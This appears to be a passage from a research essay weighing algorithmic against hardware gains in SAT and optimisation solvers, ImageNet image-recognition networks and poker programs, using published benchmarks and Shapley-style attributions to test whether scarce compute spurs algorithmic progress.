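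In the original version, the new solvers led 94 to 80. Fichte and colleagues then used a new archive of old programs to replace GRASP and an early version of Chaff with Jerusat and Forklift, and the lead almost disappeared. Even in the original version, the sides tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one solver on a side had solved. The experiment supports the view that algorithms and hardware contributed roughly equally.

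The choice of problems probably helped the new solvers, because developers had often tuned their programs on this set and the solvers from 2003 predate it. Other choices limited the new machine. Fichte and colleagues left out parallel solvers, which split work between many cores, because old machines could not run them properly. They capped memory at what a typical computer had in about 2002 and rejected problem sets that included recent competition problems too large for the old machine. The experiment therefore compares algorithms mainly with the speed of a single core, rather than with everything a 2019 computer could do.

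Algorithms and hardware also reinforced each other. The new machine let the old solvers solve about 49 more problems and the new solvers 94 more. The contrast is sharper among solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to represent different eras. His plain DPLL solver solved six problems on the old machine and four on the new one, while his CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. The formula for the algorithmic share assumes that a given speed-up is worth the same with any algorithm, which was clearly not true here.

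MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, did worse on the old machine than Glucose, a solver three years older. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that MapleSat19's data structures and settings suited modern hardware too closely. Some of what counts as algorithmic progress in SAT may therefore be adaptation to bigger computers, as the forum post suggested for chess engines.

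To measure the effect of algorithms alone over a longer period, Biere and colleagues repaired 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, mostly competition winners, and ran them on identical machines with six sets of competition problems. Newer solvers did better on every set, with some variation, and most of the improvement came in jumps every three to five years. The study was a response to a claim by the inventors of GRASP, João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they helped to run the competition or entered it. Developers also tune new solvers on old competition problems, but the newer solvers did better even on problems from 2002, which they are unlikely to have been tuned for.

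### Linear and mixed-integer programming

In linear programming, a solver chooses quantities, such as how much of each product to make, to minimise a cost or maximise a profit within certain limits. The cost or profit and the limits are all weighted sums of those quantities. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, but a solver typically begins by ignoring that requirement. If the best answer uses 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most two trucks and another with at least three, and repeats the process in each. It discards any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far, and, as in SAT, good algorithms avoid most of the search.

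The 43-million-fold speed-up in production planning comes from a single linear model. *Algorithms vs Moore's Law* (2015) quotes the government report, which credits the figure to the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. According to the report, the model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. The 82 years must be an estimate, and one model is weak evidence of the typical speed-up.

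Algorithmic speedups averaged over many models are smaller than Grötschel's factor of 43,000 for the production-planning model. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004 algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times faster and machines made it 1,600 times faster. The algorithmic share is 52% on Bixby's figures, compared with 61% for the production-planning model.

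For mixed-integer programming, estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on the method. Bixby tested twelve successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, and multiplied the speed-ups from each version to the next to get a total of more than 29,000-fold between 1991 and 2007. Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly on 1,734 problems and found an average speed-up of only 68-fold.

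The time limit explains much of the difference. On a slightly larger set of problems, the 1991 version solved only 15% within 30,000 seconds, while the 2007 version solved 67%. If the old version would have needed ten years for a problem, a direct test still records 30,000 seconds. Hernandez and Brown note that such limits make old solvers look better than they were. Multiplying the speed-ups between neighbouring versions reduces this distortion, because those versions can solve more of the same problems. But it assumes that gains measured on different groups of problems would all apply to the same group.

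Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured hardware and algorithmic gains separately in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. The same old code ran about 20 times faster on a modern desktop processor than on a Pentium III. They then ran old and new solvers on the modern machine, using the fastest solver of each generation for each problem. Algorithms had become about nine times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming. On a log scale, algorithms therefore account for 42% of the total speedup in linear programming and 57% in mixed-integer programming.

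The factor of 50 covers only 105 problems that both generations could solve within a day. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection within a day on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. Koch and colleagues chose not to convert these failures into a speed-up, because the result depends on the time limit. If they had counted each failure as taking the full time allowed, the measured gain on the 2017 collection would have been a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. The longer limit alone would have raised the algorithmic share from 55% to 66%.

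The algorithms' factor of 50 also includes some extra compute, because the new solvers could use up to eight cores at once, while the old ones mostly used one. The hardware gain of 20 counts only one core of the new machine. In another test, a core ran at about half speed while the others were busy, so eight cores would give a hardware gain of about 80. With that figure, the mixed-integer share would fall to 47%, or lower if the factor of 50 excluded help from the extra cores.

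### How small were the budgets?

A SAT solver in the main competition has a very small compute budget by the standards of modern AI. At a few billion operations a second, 5,000 seconds on one core is roughly 10^13 operations, about a thousandth of the 10^16 that already counts as tiny for training a language model. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, each solver in the 2026 main event also had only 32 GB of memory.

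These limits are contest rules and do not mean that researchers lacked compute. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* that the main event had 400 problems. Testing a new idea on all of them would take at most about 560 core-hours, which a small university cluster can provide overnight. Research compute was therefore fairly plentiful compared with what a test required, even though each run was small. This removes one of the main obstacles that a compute shortage would normally create for algorithm developers.

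Small compute budgets also suited users, because someone who buys a solver usually wants an answer on an ordinary computer within minutes or hours. In the 1980s, developers began to sell linear-programming software for personal computers, and *The Age of Optimization* (1994) describes the latest advances reaching people through inexpensive, portable programs. Some problems take much longer. Koch and colleagues describe a linear program with 29 million variables that nobody could solve when it became public in 2008. A year later, a researcher solved it by running CPLEX for 139 days. Newer software on an 88-core machine needed 16.5 hours.

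The competition has offered larger budgets too. Its cloud event, which began in 2020, let one solver use 1,600 threads (parallel streams of instructions), according to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025). The organisers dropped the event in 2025 because running it demanded too much of the Amazon staff, who had spent a lot of time debugging poorly tested entries. That year 26 solvers entered the single-core event and eight entered the parallel event, which ran on Amazon's machines. When the cloud event returned in 2026, only one solver qualified.

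Developers thus put most of their effort into the kind of computing that was easiest to obtain and test. Acemoglu's market-size effect implies something similar, since a large number of single-core users makes single-core algorithms more worthwhile to develop. The contest adds another incentive, because entrants who all have the same machine and the same time can win only by writing a better program. This incentive could lead to more efficient algorithms even if compute were almost free, and it would be just as strong if the fixed budget were a hundred times larger.

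### Would more compute have helped?

Algorithms may instead account for a large share of the progress because extra compute achieved little, whatever the budget. In the worst case, the number of steps known SAT algorithms take grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^(cn) steps, where c depends on the algorithm. If c is 1, a budget of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, is enough for 40 variables. A machine a thousand times faster raises the limit only to about 50. An algorithm that halves c raises it to 80 on the old machine. With the old algorithm, that would take a machine about a trillion times faster.

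In this example, the algorithms' share grows with the size of the problem. At 40 variables, the new algorithm needs 2^20 steps instead of 2^40, a gain of 2^20. If the hardware gain is 2^10, the algorithm's share is 67%. At 80 variables, the algorithm's gain is 2^40 and its share is 80%. Larger compute budgets let researchers attempt larger problems, so they would make algorithms look more important, the opposite of what the scarcity hypothesis predicts.

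The same point holds more generally. Suppose each doubling of compute lets a solver solve s more problems, and a new algorithm lets it solve A more at any given budget. The algorithm is then worth A/s doublings of compute. If compute doubled D times over the same period, the algorithmic share is

(A/s) / (A/s + D) = A / (A + s·D)

A new algorithm might let a solver solve 20 more problems over a period in which compute doubles five times. The algorithm's share of the progress is 29% if each doubling adds ten problems, but 80% if each adds only one. The algorithm contributes the same 20 problems in both cases, but matching it with compute would take more doublings in the second. Algorithms therefore account for a larger share of progress when returns to compute are low, whatever the size of the budget.

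Recent competition results suggest that returns are indeed small at current budgets. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the research group behind the solver Mallob, reports how many problems the winners solved:

| 2026 event | Cores | Time limit | Core-seconds per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

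The cloud event allowed five times as many core-seconds as the parallel event, and Mallob solved one more problem. The runner-up in the parallel event solved 282, so the choice of solver mattered far more than the additional compute. The comparison is inexact because the main event used a different winning program and stricter rules on proofs, and dividing a search among 800 cores wastes some of the work. The extra cores mainly made Mallob faster, since it solved as many problems in a fifth of the time.

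Mixed-integer programming shows a similar pattern without the complication of parallel search. Koch and colleagues found that the old solvers could solve only 14 more problems in 24 hours than in two, whereas newer algorithms made 149 more solvable. In their view, faster machines mostly reduce the time needed for problems that can already be solved, and only better algorithms make many new ones solvable.

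Extra compute helped much more in the time-leap experiment, where the new machine doubled the number of problems that new solvers could solve. But 900 seconds on a 1999 processor is a tiny budget, perhaps equal to a minute on a modern one, and many problems needed only slightly more. Returns to compute seem to have been high at such budgets and low at those of recent competitions. If so, low returns may explain why algorithms account for a large share of progress today, but they don't explain an even split in the earlier period well.

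The selection of problems may also exaggerate how little extra compute helps. The SAT Competition asks each team in the main event to submit 20 new problems. At least ten must take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. This rule favours problems that current solvers can handle. Koch and colleagues point out that people who build mixed-integer models also avoid ones their software cannot handle. A collection that included more hard problems might contain more that could be solved with ten or a hundred times the compute.

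### Why real problems are easier than the worst case

Fichte and colleagues found that Glucose solved nearly 44,000 problems from an older public collection in an average of 0.36 seconds each, although a running time of 2^(cn) would make most practical problems hopeless. Researchers lack a good theory of why solvers do so well, but the structure of practical formulas is clearly part of the reason. In a formula that describes a circuit, most variables stand for signals inside the circuit, and their values follow from the inputs. If 30 inputs determine the other 10,000 variables, a solver has at most 2^30 combinations to search instead of 2^10,030. A learned clause can then rule out a large share of the remaining combinations. Some solvers also detect symmetries to avoid searching equivalent combinations separately.

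Progress in solvers has therefore come mostly from exploiting structure rather than from a steady fall in c, so the gains are very uneven. Koch and colleagues list nine mixed-integer problems on which they compared an old solver on an old machine with a new solver on a new one. The smallest speed-up was 33-fold and the largest was nearly 44,000-fold. On the problem with the largest speed-up, the old solver had examined 28,354 branches and the new one needed no branching. An average gain doesn't show this variation, and a different collection of problems could give algorithms a very different share of the progress.

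An algorithm that avoids branching also makes extra cores much less useful, since they help mainly by exploring different branches at the same time. Old solvers could solve two of the 339 mixed-integer problems without branching, and new ones could solve 25. For those problems, better algorithms replaced compute. In Knuth's SAT solvers, however, clause learning made a faster machine far more useful. Both kinds of advance came from fields with small budgets, although economic theory suggests that scarcity should encourage only the kind that replaces compute.

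### Did algorithms improve faster when hardware slowed?

If induced innovation occurred, algorithms should have improved faster after single-core hardware progress slowed in the 2000s. The measurements for linear and mixed-integer programming allow a rough test. The annual rates in the table spread each total gain evenly over the period.

| Field and period | Algorithmic gain | Gain per year | Hardware gain | Hardware gain per year |
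|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1988–2004 (Bixby) | 3,300 | 66% | 1,600 | 59% |
| Linear, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 9 | 12% | 20 | 16% |
| Mixed-integer, 1991–2007 (Lodi's direct test) | 68 | 30% | not measured | not measured |
| Mixed-integer, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 50 | 22% | 20 | 16% |

Algorithmic progress did not speed up, so the figures don't support the claim that slower hardware progress led to faster algorithmic progress. In linear programming, algorithmic progress slowed along with hardware progress, and the algorithmic share fell from 52% to 42%. In mixed-integer programming, it slowed slightly by Lodi's cautious measure, and by much more if Bixby's factor of 29,000 is more accurate. Small differences in these rates mean little because the periods overlap and the test problems differ. Researchers may also have used up the best ideas. Koch and colleagues say that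 each new idea now helps a smaller group of problems.

Better machines made better algorithms possible several times in the field's history. In the 1960s, one mixed-integer solver ran on a computer that had only tape storage, so it had to follow each branch to the end before trying another. According to Bixby, the more capable machines of the 1970s let developers test ideas that would not have worked on earlier computers, including better ways to choose which branch to explore. More recently, larger memories let linear-programming solvers handle models that would not have fit before.

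A comparison from 1986 is also hard to reconcile with induced innovation. Ramesh Sharda and a colleague tested linear-programming software for personal computers against a leading program on an IBM mainframe. By Bixby's calculation, the best personal-computer program was about 166 times slower, although the machine was only about 15 times slower. The remaining factor of 11 suggests that people with less compute also had less efficient software. However, personal-computer programs were new, while specialists had spent years fitting mainframe programs to their machines. The gap therefore reflects past investment as well as any effect of scarcity.

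The largest single jump in Bixby's mixed-integer tests, a tenfold speed-up in 1998, came from theory that mathematicians had been publishing for about thirty years. Commercial developers had adopted almost none of it until CPLEX's developers set out to include as much as they could. Popp's finding that useful existing knowledge encourages invention fits this episode better than an explanation based on changes in the price of compute.

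Small compute budgets therefore seem a weak explanation for why SAT and optimisation solvers improved through algorithms. The algorithmic share more likely rose in recent decades because these solvers could use little of the growth in computing power, most of which came from adding cores and, later, from graphics processors. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, which work best on dense blocks of numbers and not on the mostly empty tables in these problems. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers are using them more effectively for linear programs. If usable compute now grows faster, the algorithmic share could fall even if researchers keep improving the algorithms at the same rate.

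## How much do the ImageNet gains depend on the small budgets they were measured at?

Unlike SAT solvers, which could make little use of extra compute, image-recognition networks could use a great deal of it, and their budgets grew from tiny to very large within three decades. This makes them a good case for checking whether an algorithmic gain measured on a small budget also holds on a large one.

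### A 1989 network with modern methods

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a neural network that read handwritten digits from American mail. The network had about 9,760 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through the images and three days on a workstation, or roughly 6 × 10^10 operations, less than a millionth of what training AlexNet took in 2012. The network misread 5.0% of 2,007 test images.

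It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Reusing filters keeps the number of parameters low but doesn't save operations, because the network still has to apply each filter everywhere. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues wrote that they wanted few parameters in a related network because one with too many would not generalise to new digits. They cut the number to 2,578, a quarter of what an earlier design had used, and training still took three days. A shortage of labelled images shaped the design at least as much as a shortage of compute did.

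In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than on the original hardware. The original images no longer exist, so he replaced them with shrunken digits from a later collection. His copy misread 82 test images, compared with 102 for the original. He then added modern methods one at a time, without enlarging the network or the training set.

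| Change, added to those above it | Passes | Test images misread | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| Modern measure of error for training to reduce | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
| Modern procedure for adjusting parameters | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and simpler artificial neurons | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors, but the final version needed 3.5 times as many passes through the training data as the first. Karpathy found that extra passes alone did little for the old methods. Shifting the images gives the network something slightly different to learn from on each pass, which makes longer training worthwhile. Better algorithms and more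 compute complemented each other here, as they did in Knuth's SAT solvers.

More data helped too. With 50,000 training images, the old methods made 54 errors and the modern ones made 24. If the methods are added first, they remove 50 errors and the data removes another 8. If the data is added first, it removes 28 and the methods remove another 30. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which attributes 40 of the 58 errors removed, or 69%, to the methods. That share includes any contribution from the extra passes.

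Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. He tried a miniature transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, with about as many parameters and operations as the old network, and it did worse. Other standard techniques, such as residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), mostly help to train much larger networks. Several of the most important ideas of the next 33 years would therefore have looked worthless on a budget of 10^11 operations. Karpathy concluded that a researcher sent back to 1989 would eventually need a bigger computer to progress further.

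### Repeating AlexNet for less

Hernandez and Brown set a target of 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. Their copy of AlexNet reached the target after 90 passes through the training images. They compared it with 15 later networks, mostly by training public versions with the suggested settings. To calculate the compute each network needed, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in a pass and the number of passes it took to reach the target. The compute needed halved about every 16 months. The table shows the networks that set a new record for least compute.

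| Network | Year | Passes | Operations | Algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 6.1 × 10^16 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 44 |

Hernandez and Brown credit the gains mainly to sparser connections, residual connections, batch normalisation (a technique similar to layer normalisation), automated searches for better designs, and networks of a more suitable size. They did not isolate the effect of each. The inventors of batch normalisation had reported that it cut the compute needed to match an earlier network 14-fold. Multiplying that by GoogLeNet's 4.3 would give about 60, more than the overall gain of 44, so the separate gains must overlap or depend on the accuracy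 target.

The factor of 44 depends on how long AlexNet trained and how the newer networks were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the data, and if its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how fast the newer networks learn, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. The algorithmic share changes less. With an 11-fold hardware gain, lowering the algorithmic gain from 44-fold to 30-fold reduces the share from 61% to 59%, and lowering it to a quarter of 44 reduces the share to 50%.

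AlexNet was a leading system in 2012, but matching its accuracy soon took very little compute by the standards of newer systems. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that its largest network used about 4.3 × 10^21 operations and 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU chips. BiT-L, a convolutional network from about the same time, took 9,900 core-days. If it ran the same number of operations per core-day, it used about 1.7 × 10^22 operations. That is over a million times what EfficientNet needed to match AlexNet, even allowing for differences in how the studies count operations.

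These figures also let us compare the algorithmic gain with compute growth in image classification, which is fairer than using the 300,000-fold rise for AI as a whole. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* puts AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 operations, so compute grew about 36,000-fold from AlexNet to BiT-L. With that growth, a 44-fold gain gives algorithms a 27% share of the progress, close to the earlier figure of 23%. But researchers measured the gain at the bottom of this range of compute budgets, and the calculation assumes that it also holds at the top.

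### What a low target leaves out

Hernandez and Brown measure how much compute a network needs to match AlexNet's accuracy, so they don't count improvements beyond it. By their measure, ResNet-50, one of the decade's most influential designs, was only a minor saving. This 2015 network, built around residual connections, needed 1.2 × 10^17 operations, a 2.2-fold reduction from AlexNet. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more operations than AlexNet. But with further training, ResNet-50 reached a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, cutting the error from 21% to 7%. AlexNet's accuracy had levelled off well below that, so more passes over the training data would not have closed the gap.

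Their measure also starts too late to count AlexNet's own contribution. No earlier system had matched its accuracy, and enlarging one until it did might have taken an enormous amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown therefore think that their figure of 44 may strongly underestimate the progress in image classification. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which covers AI models more generally, estimates progress both from newer models that match an old capability with less compute and from newer models that are more capable with the same compute. ResNet-50 would show much more progress on the second measure.

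EfficientNet's gain over ResNet-50 was about the same at AlexNet's accuracy as at ResNet-50's somewhat higher accuracy. To reach ResNet-50's accuracy, EfficientNet needed about 10 times less compute than ResNet-50, which implies that compute requirements halved every 17 months. To reach AlexNet's accuracy, it needed 20 times less, but partly because ResNet-50 was too large for such an easy target. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, it needed 2.1 times less compute, which would reduce EfficientNet's gain to roughly 9-fold. However, even ResNet-50's accuracy took little compute to reach by 2020, so the comparison covers only the lower end of the budgets.

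### Networks for phones

The list of record-setters contains some evidence for induced innovation. MobileNet and ShuffleNet were designed to run on the small processors in phones and other mobile devices. MobileNet and the two versions of ShuffleNet raised the algorithmic gain from 4.3 to 25, which is nearly half of the total on a log scale. Their developers wanted fewer operations per image when the network was in use, and networks with that property also turned out to need little compute to train.

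Compute was scarce on the device in this case, while the compute available for research and training was growing quickly. Phones were also a very large market, so Acemoglu's market-size effect could explain the effort just as well as the shortage could.

A low target favours designs of this kind. The small capacity of a network made for a phone helps it reach 79.1% accuracy with little compute, but makes 90% harder to reach. If Hernandez and Brown had chosen a target that only large networks could reach, other designs would have set the records, even if the overall rate of progress had been the same.

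EfficientNet, which set the last record, was developed with abundant compute, using an automated search to find its design. It needed 1.8 times less compute than the best ShuffleNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, so the factor of 44 leaves out the compute used in the search. A team without enough research compute for such a search could have used the network, but would have had trouble finding it.

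### Splitting the credit across 124 models

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided a single target. For *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* they collected published ImageNet results for 124 models, along with each model's year, training compute and number of training images. They left out later copies of earlier models, and networks from automated design searches. Their accuracy measure, P, is the share of test images for which the model's first guess is right, and they fitted the equation

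P = σ(C) · σ(D)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a log scale. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of either one limits accuracy, however plentiful the other is. Effective compute depends on the year as well as on the operations used:

C = α₁ + α_year · (year - 2012) + α_compute · ln(compute)

One year of better algorithms adds α_year to C, and doubling compute adds ln(2) · α_compute. Algorithms therefore halve the compute required every ln(2) · α_compute / α_year years. The fitted values are 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute, which gives about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the model to many random resamples of their data. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

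Over seven years, a halving time of 8.95 months gives a 670-fold algorithmic gain, but the ends of that interval give gains of 10-fold and 13-million-fold. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain is well inside this range. The two studies don't really conflict, because the rate estimated from the 124 models is so imprecise.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because their target was low. They calculated the halving time for several targets:

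| Target accuracy (first guess) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

AlexNet's accuracy on this measure was about 63%, so the table implies a halving time of seven to eight months at AlexNet's level. That is still about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the low target explains little of the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu also point to better software for running networks on graphics processors, which benefits re-creations of old networks. But faster software mainly lets a machine do more operations per second, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations.

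The collapse at 88% comes from a ceiling in the fitted model. With the methods of 2012 and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, σ(D) is about 0.86, so accuracy could not exceed 86% with any amount of compute. Reaching a higher target with those methods would take infinite compute, which makes the algorithmic gain infinite too. The choice of target therefore matters far more near the ceiling than well below it, where it has only a small effect.

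Erdil and Besiroglu then used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement from one well-known model to another. The last column of the table shows the algorithms' share when data is left out.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data | Algorithms, without data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change | 65% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% | 39% |
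| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e, a very large later network | 42% | 44% | 15% | 49% |

The algorithms' share of the gains fell as compute budgets grew, as the scarcity hypothesis predicts. Some of the fall came from data, because BiT-L trained on far more images than AlexNet and ResNet-50, which both used the same set. The fall is still large when the effect of the extra data is excluded.

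The fall in the algorithmic share cannot be evidence that scarcity made researchers more inventive, because Erdil and Besiroglu's model assumes that algorithms improved at the same rate every year. They made that assumption because their data were too poor to show whether the rate had changed. In their model, the share fell because compute and data grew faster, so the result supports only the arithmetic claim.

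Erdil and Besiroglu suggest something closer to inducement. They split algorithmic progress into improvements that make better use of compute and those that make better use of data. Compute-saving improvements contributed 11 times as much as data-saving ones between AlexNet and ResNet-50, but about seven times as much between AlexNet and ViT-e. In their view, this is consistent with compute budgets having grown fast enough to reduce the need for compute-saving algorithms. But their model holds the yearly rate of each kind of improvement constant, so the change in the ratio doesn't show that researchers shifted their attention away from saving compute.

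### The Vision Transformer as a test of scale

A better test is to run two designs at several scales and see whether the ranking changes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google did this with the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them as a language model processes words. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer. A convolutional network is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears, while the Vision Transformer has to learn nearly all of this from its training images.

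Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional networks on three sets of images: ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, a larger version with 14 million, and Google's private JFT collection, with 303 million. They then trained each network a little further on ImageNet and tested it there. After training on ImageNet alone, the transformers did worse than convolutional networks of comparable size. A large transformer scored 76.5%, below the 77.9% of a smaller one, because it fitted its training images too closely. After training on JFT, the transformers did better than the convolutional networks, and the same large design scored 87.1%, above the smaller one's 84.2%.

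A laboratory that had only ImageNet would have concluded that the new design was worse than the old one. Other experiments in the paper suggest that the gain was hidden by the small amount of data rather than by a small compute budget. In one, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the networks on random subsets of JFT. A small transformer did much worse than ResNet-50 with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more, although the two needed similar amounts of compute.

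In the other experiment, every network trained on the full JFT collection while the compute varied. A transformer reached 80.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 5.5 × 10^19 operations and a ResNet with 9.6 × 10^19, an algorithmic gain of a factor of 1.7. At about 87%, a transformer used 1.6 × 10^21 operations and a ResNet 3.3 × 10^21, a factor of 2.1. Averaged over five test collections, transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same accuracy.

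The gain thus barely changed over a nearly 30-fold range of compute. In the earlier formula for a scale-dependent gain, these two points give a ratio of about 1.06 between the exponents, where 1 would mean the gain does not depend on scale. Two points are too few for a precise estimate, and even the smallest of these runs used over 100 times as much compute as AlexNet. Karpathy's failed miniature transformer used very little compute, but he also had little data, so his result cannot separate the effects of the two.

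Data and compute are still hard to separate in practice. A network needs more operations for one pass through 303 million images than through 1.3 million, and few teams with small compute budgets would collect the larger set. But the requirements were not extreme. A large transformer trained on the public collection of 14 million images scored 85.3%, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimated that training it would take about 30 days on a standard rented machine with eight TPU cores.

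The gain from one of their designs disappeared at a larger budget. This hybrid design processed the image with a convolutional network and passed the result to a transformer. With about 1.1 × 10^20 operations, a hybrid scored 84.9%, while a pure transformer scored 84.2% with twice as much compute, so the hybrid needed less than half the compute to reach the same score. At about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, some 15 times more, a hybrid and a pure transformer both scored 87.1%.

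Convolution seems to save compute and data by supplying knowledge that a large network can learn for itself. It fits the economists' description of an input-saving technology, and unsurprisingly it came from a group with 7,291 images and a workstation. Its value measured at that scale would overestimate its value at modern budgets.

### Did vision algorithms improve faster because compute was scarce?

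Solvers did not clearly improve faster than image recognition, which suggests that slow growth in compute did not strongly encourage better algorithms. The 44-fold gain in image recognition over seven years is about 72% a year. Estimates for solvers range from 12% to 66% a year for linear programming and from 22% to about 90% for mixed-integer programming. Compute grew faster for vision networks, with the largest training runs increasing some 36,000-fold in about eight years.

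The comparison leaves out how many people were working on the problem. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that yearly private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think rising investment was probably important in sustaining the rate of algorithmic progress they observed. More compute helped produce the results that attracted this money. It could therefore have sped up algorithmic research by drawing people into the field, even if it also gave each researcher less reason to save operations.

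All of these measurements describe vision research up to about 2022. Later studies of algorithmic progress, including those by Ho and colleagues and by Gundlach and colleagues, measured language models. The halving times of 9 and 16 months are therefore a poor basis for judging how fast vision algorithms are improving in 2026.

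## What do poker and chess programs show?

Progress in poker and chess programs differed more because of what extra compute could achieve in each game than because of the size of anyone's budget. Poker looks like a good example of the scarcity hypothesis because university researchers built most of the leading programs, and the compute used to prepare a program able to beat professionals fell about 1,200-fold between 2017 and 2019. In chess, by comparison, faster machines steadily improved programs for decades.

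### Why ordinary search fails at poker

A chess program looks several moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works back to the best move. This works because both players see the whole board. In poker, each player holds private cards, so a position's value depends on what the players believe about each other's cards, and those beliefs depend on how they have been playing.

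*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one player chooses first but keeps the choice hidden until the other has chosen. The second player's best strategy is to pick each option a third of the time, which makes rock, paper and scissors all worth zero to the first player. A program that looked one move ahead would rate always playing rock as highly as any other strategy, but an opponent who noticed could win every game with paper.

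A poker program also has to work out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, not just the one it has. If it bet only with the best possible hand, its opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet, so it has to bet with some weaker hands too.

These difficulties made poker much harder than its size suggests. Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes, has fewer states than checkers. Yet Bowling, Burch and colleagues note in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017) that a program's first meaningful win against poker professionals came 17 years after a program first beat the checkers world champion in a game. The no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet, has more than 10^160 decision points and is comparable in size to Go.

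### Counterfactual regret minimisation

For years, researchers avoided search and computed a strategy for the whole game in advance. They aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average if the players alternate positions.

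Linear programming can find such a strategy, but the earliest method had to list every complete plan for playing the game. A toy version of poker with six cards and 288 decision points has more than 10^86 such plans. A more compact formulation made listing them unnecessary, and by 2005 researchers had solved a game with 3.9 million decision points. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which followed in 2007, could handle much larger games because the memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of decision points rather than to the square of that number.

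CFR starts with random play and improves by playing against itself. At each decision, it calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the current strategy. It adds this difference, the regret, to a running total for the action, and then chooses actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals.

Kuhn poker, a toy game with a jack, a queen and a king, is small enough to work through one update in numbers. Two players each put one chip in the pot, receive one card and may bet one more chip. Suppose the first player holds the queen and passes, and the second player bets. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips if the second player has the jack and loses two if they have the king.

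At first both sides play at random. The second player is equally likely to hold the jack or the king and bets half the time with either, so each case has a weight of 1/4:

Fold: 1/4 × (-1) + 1/4 × (-1) = -1/2

Call: 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × (-2) = 0

Current strategy, half of each: -1/4

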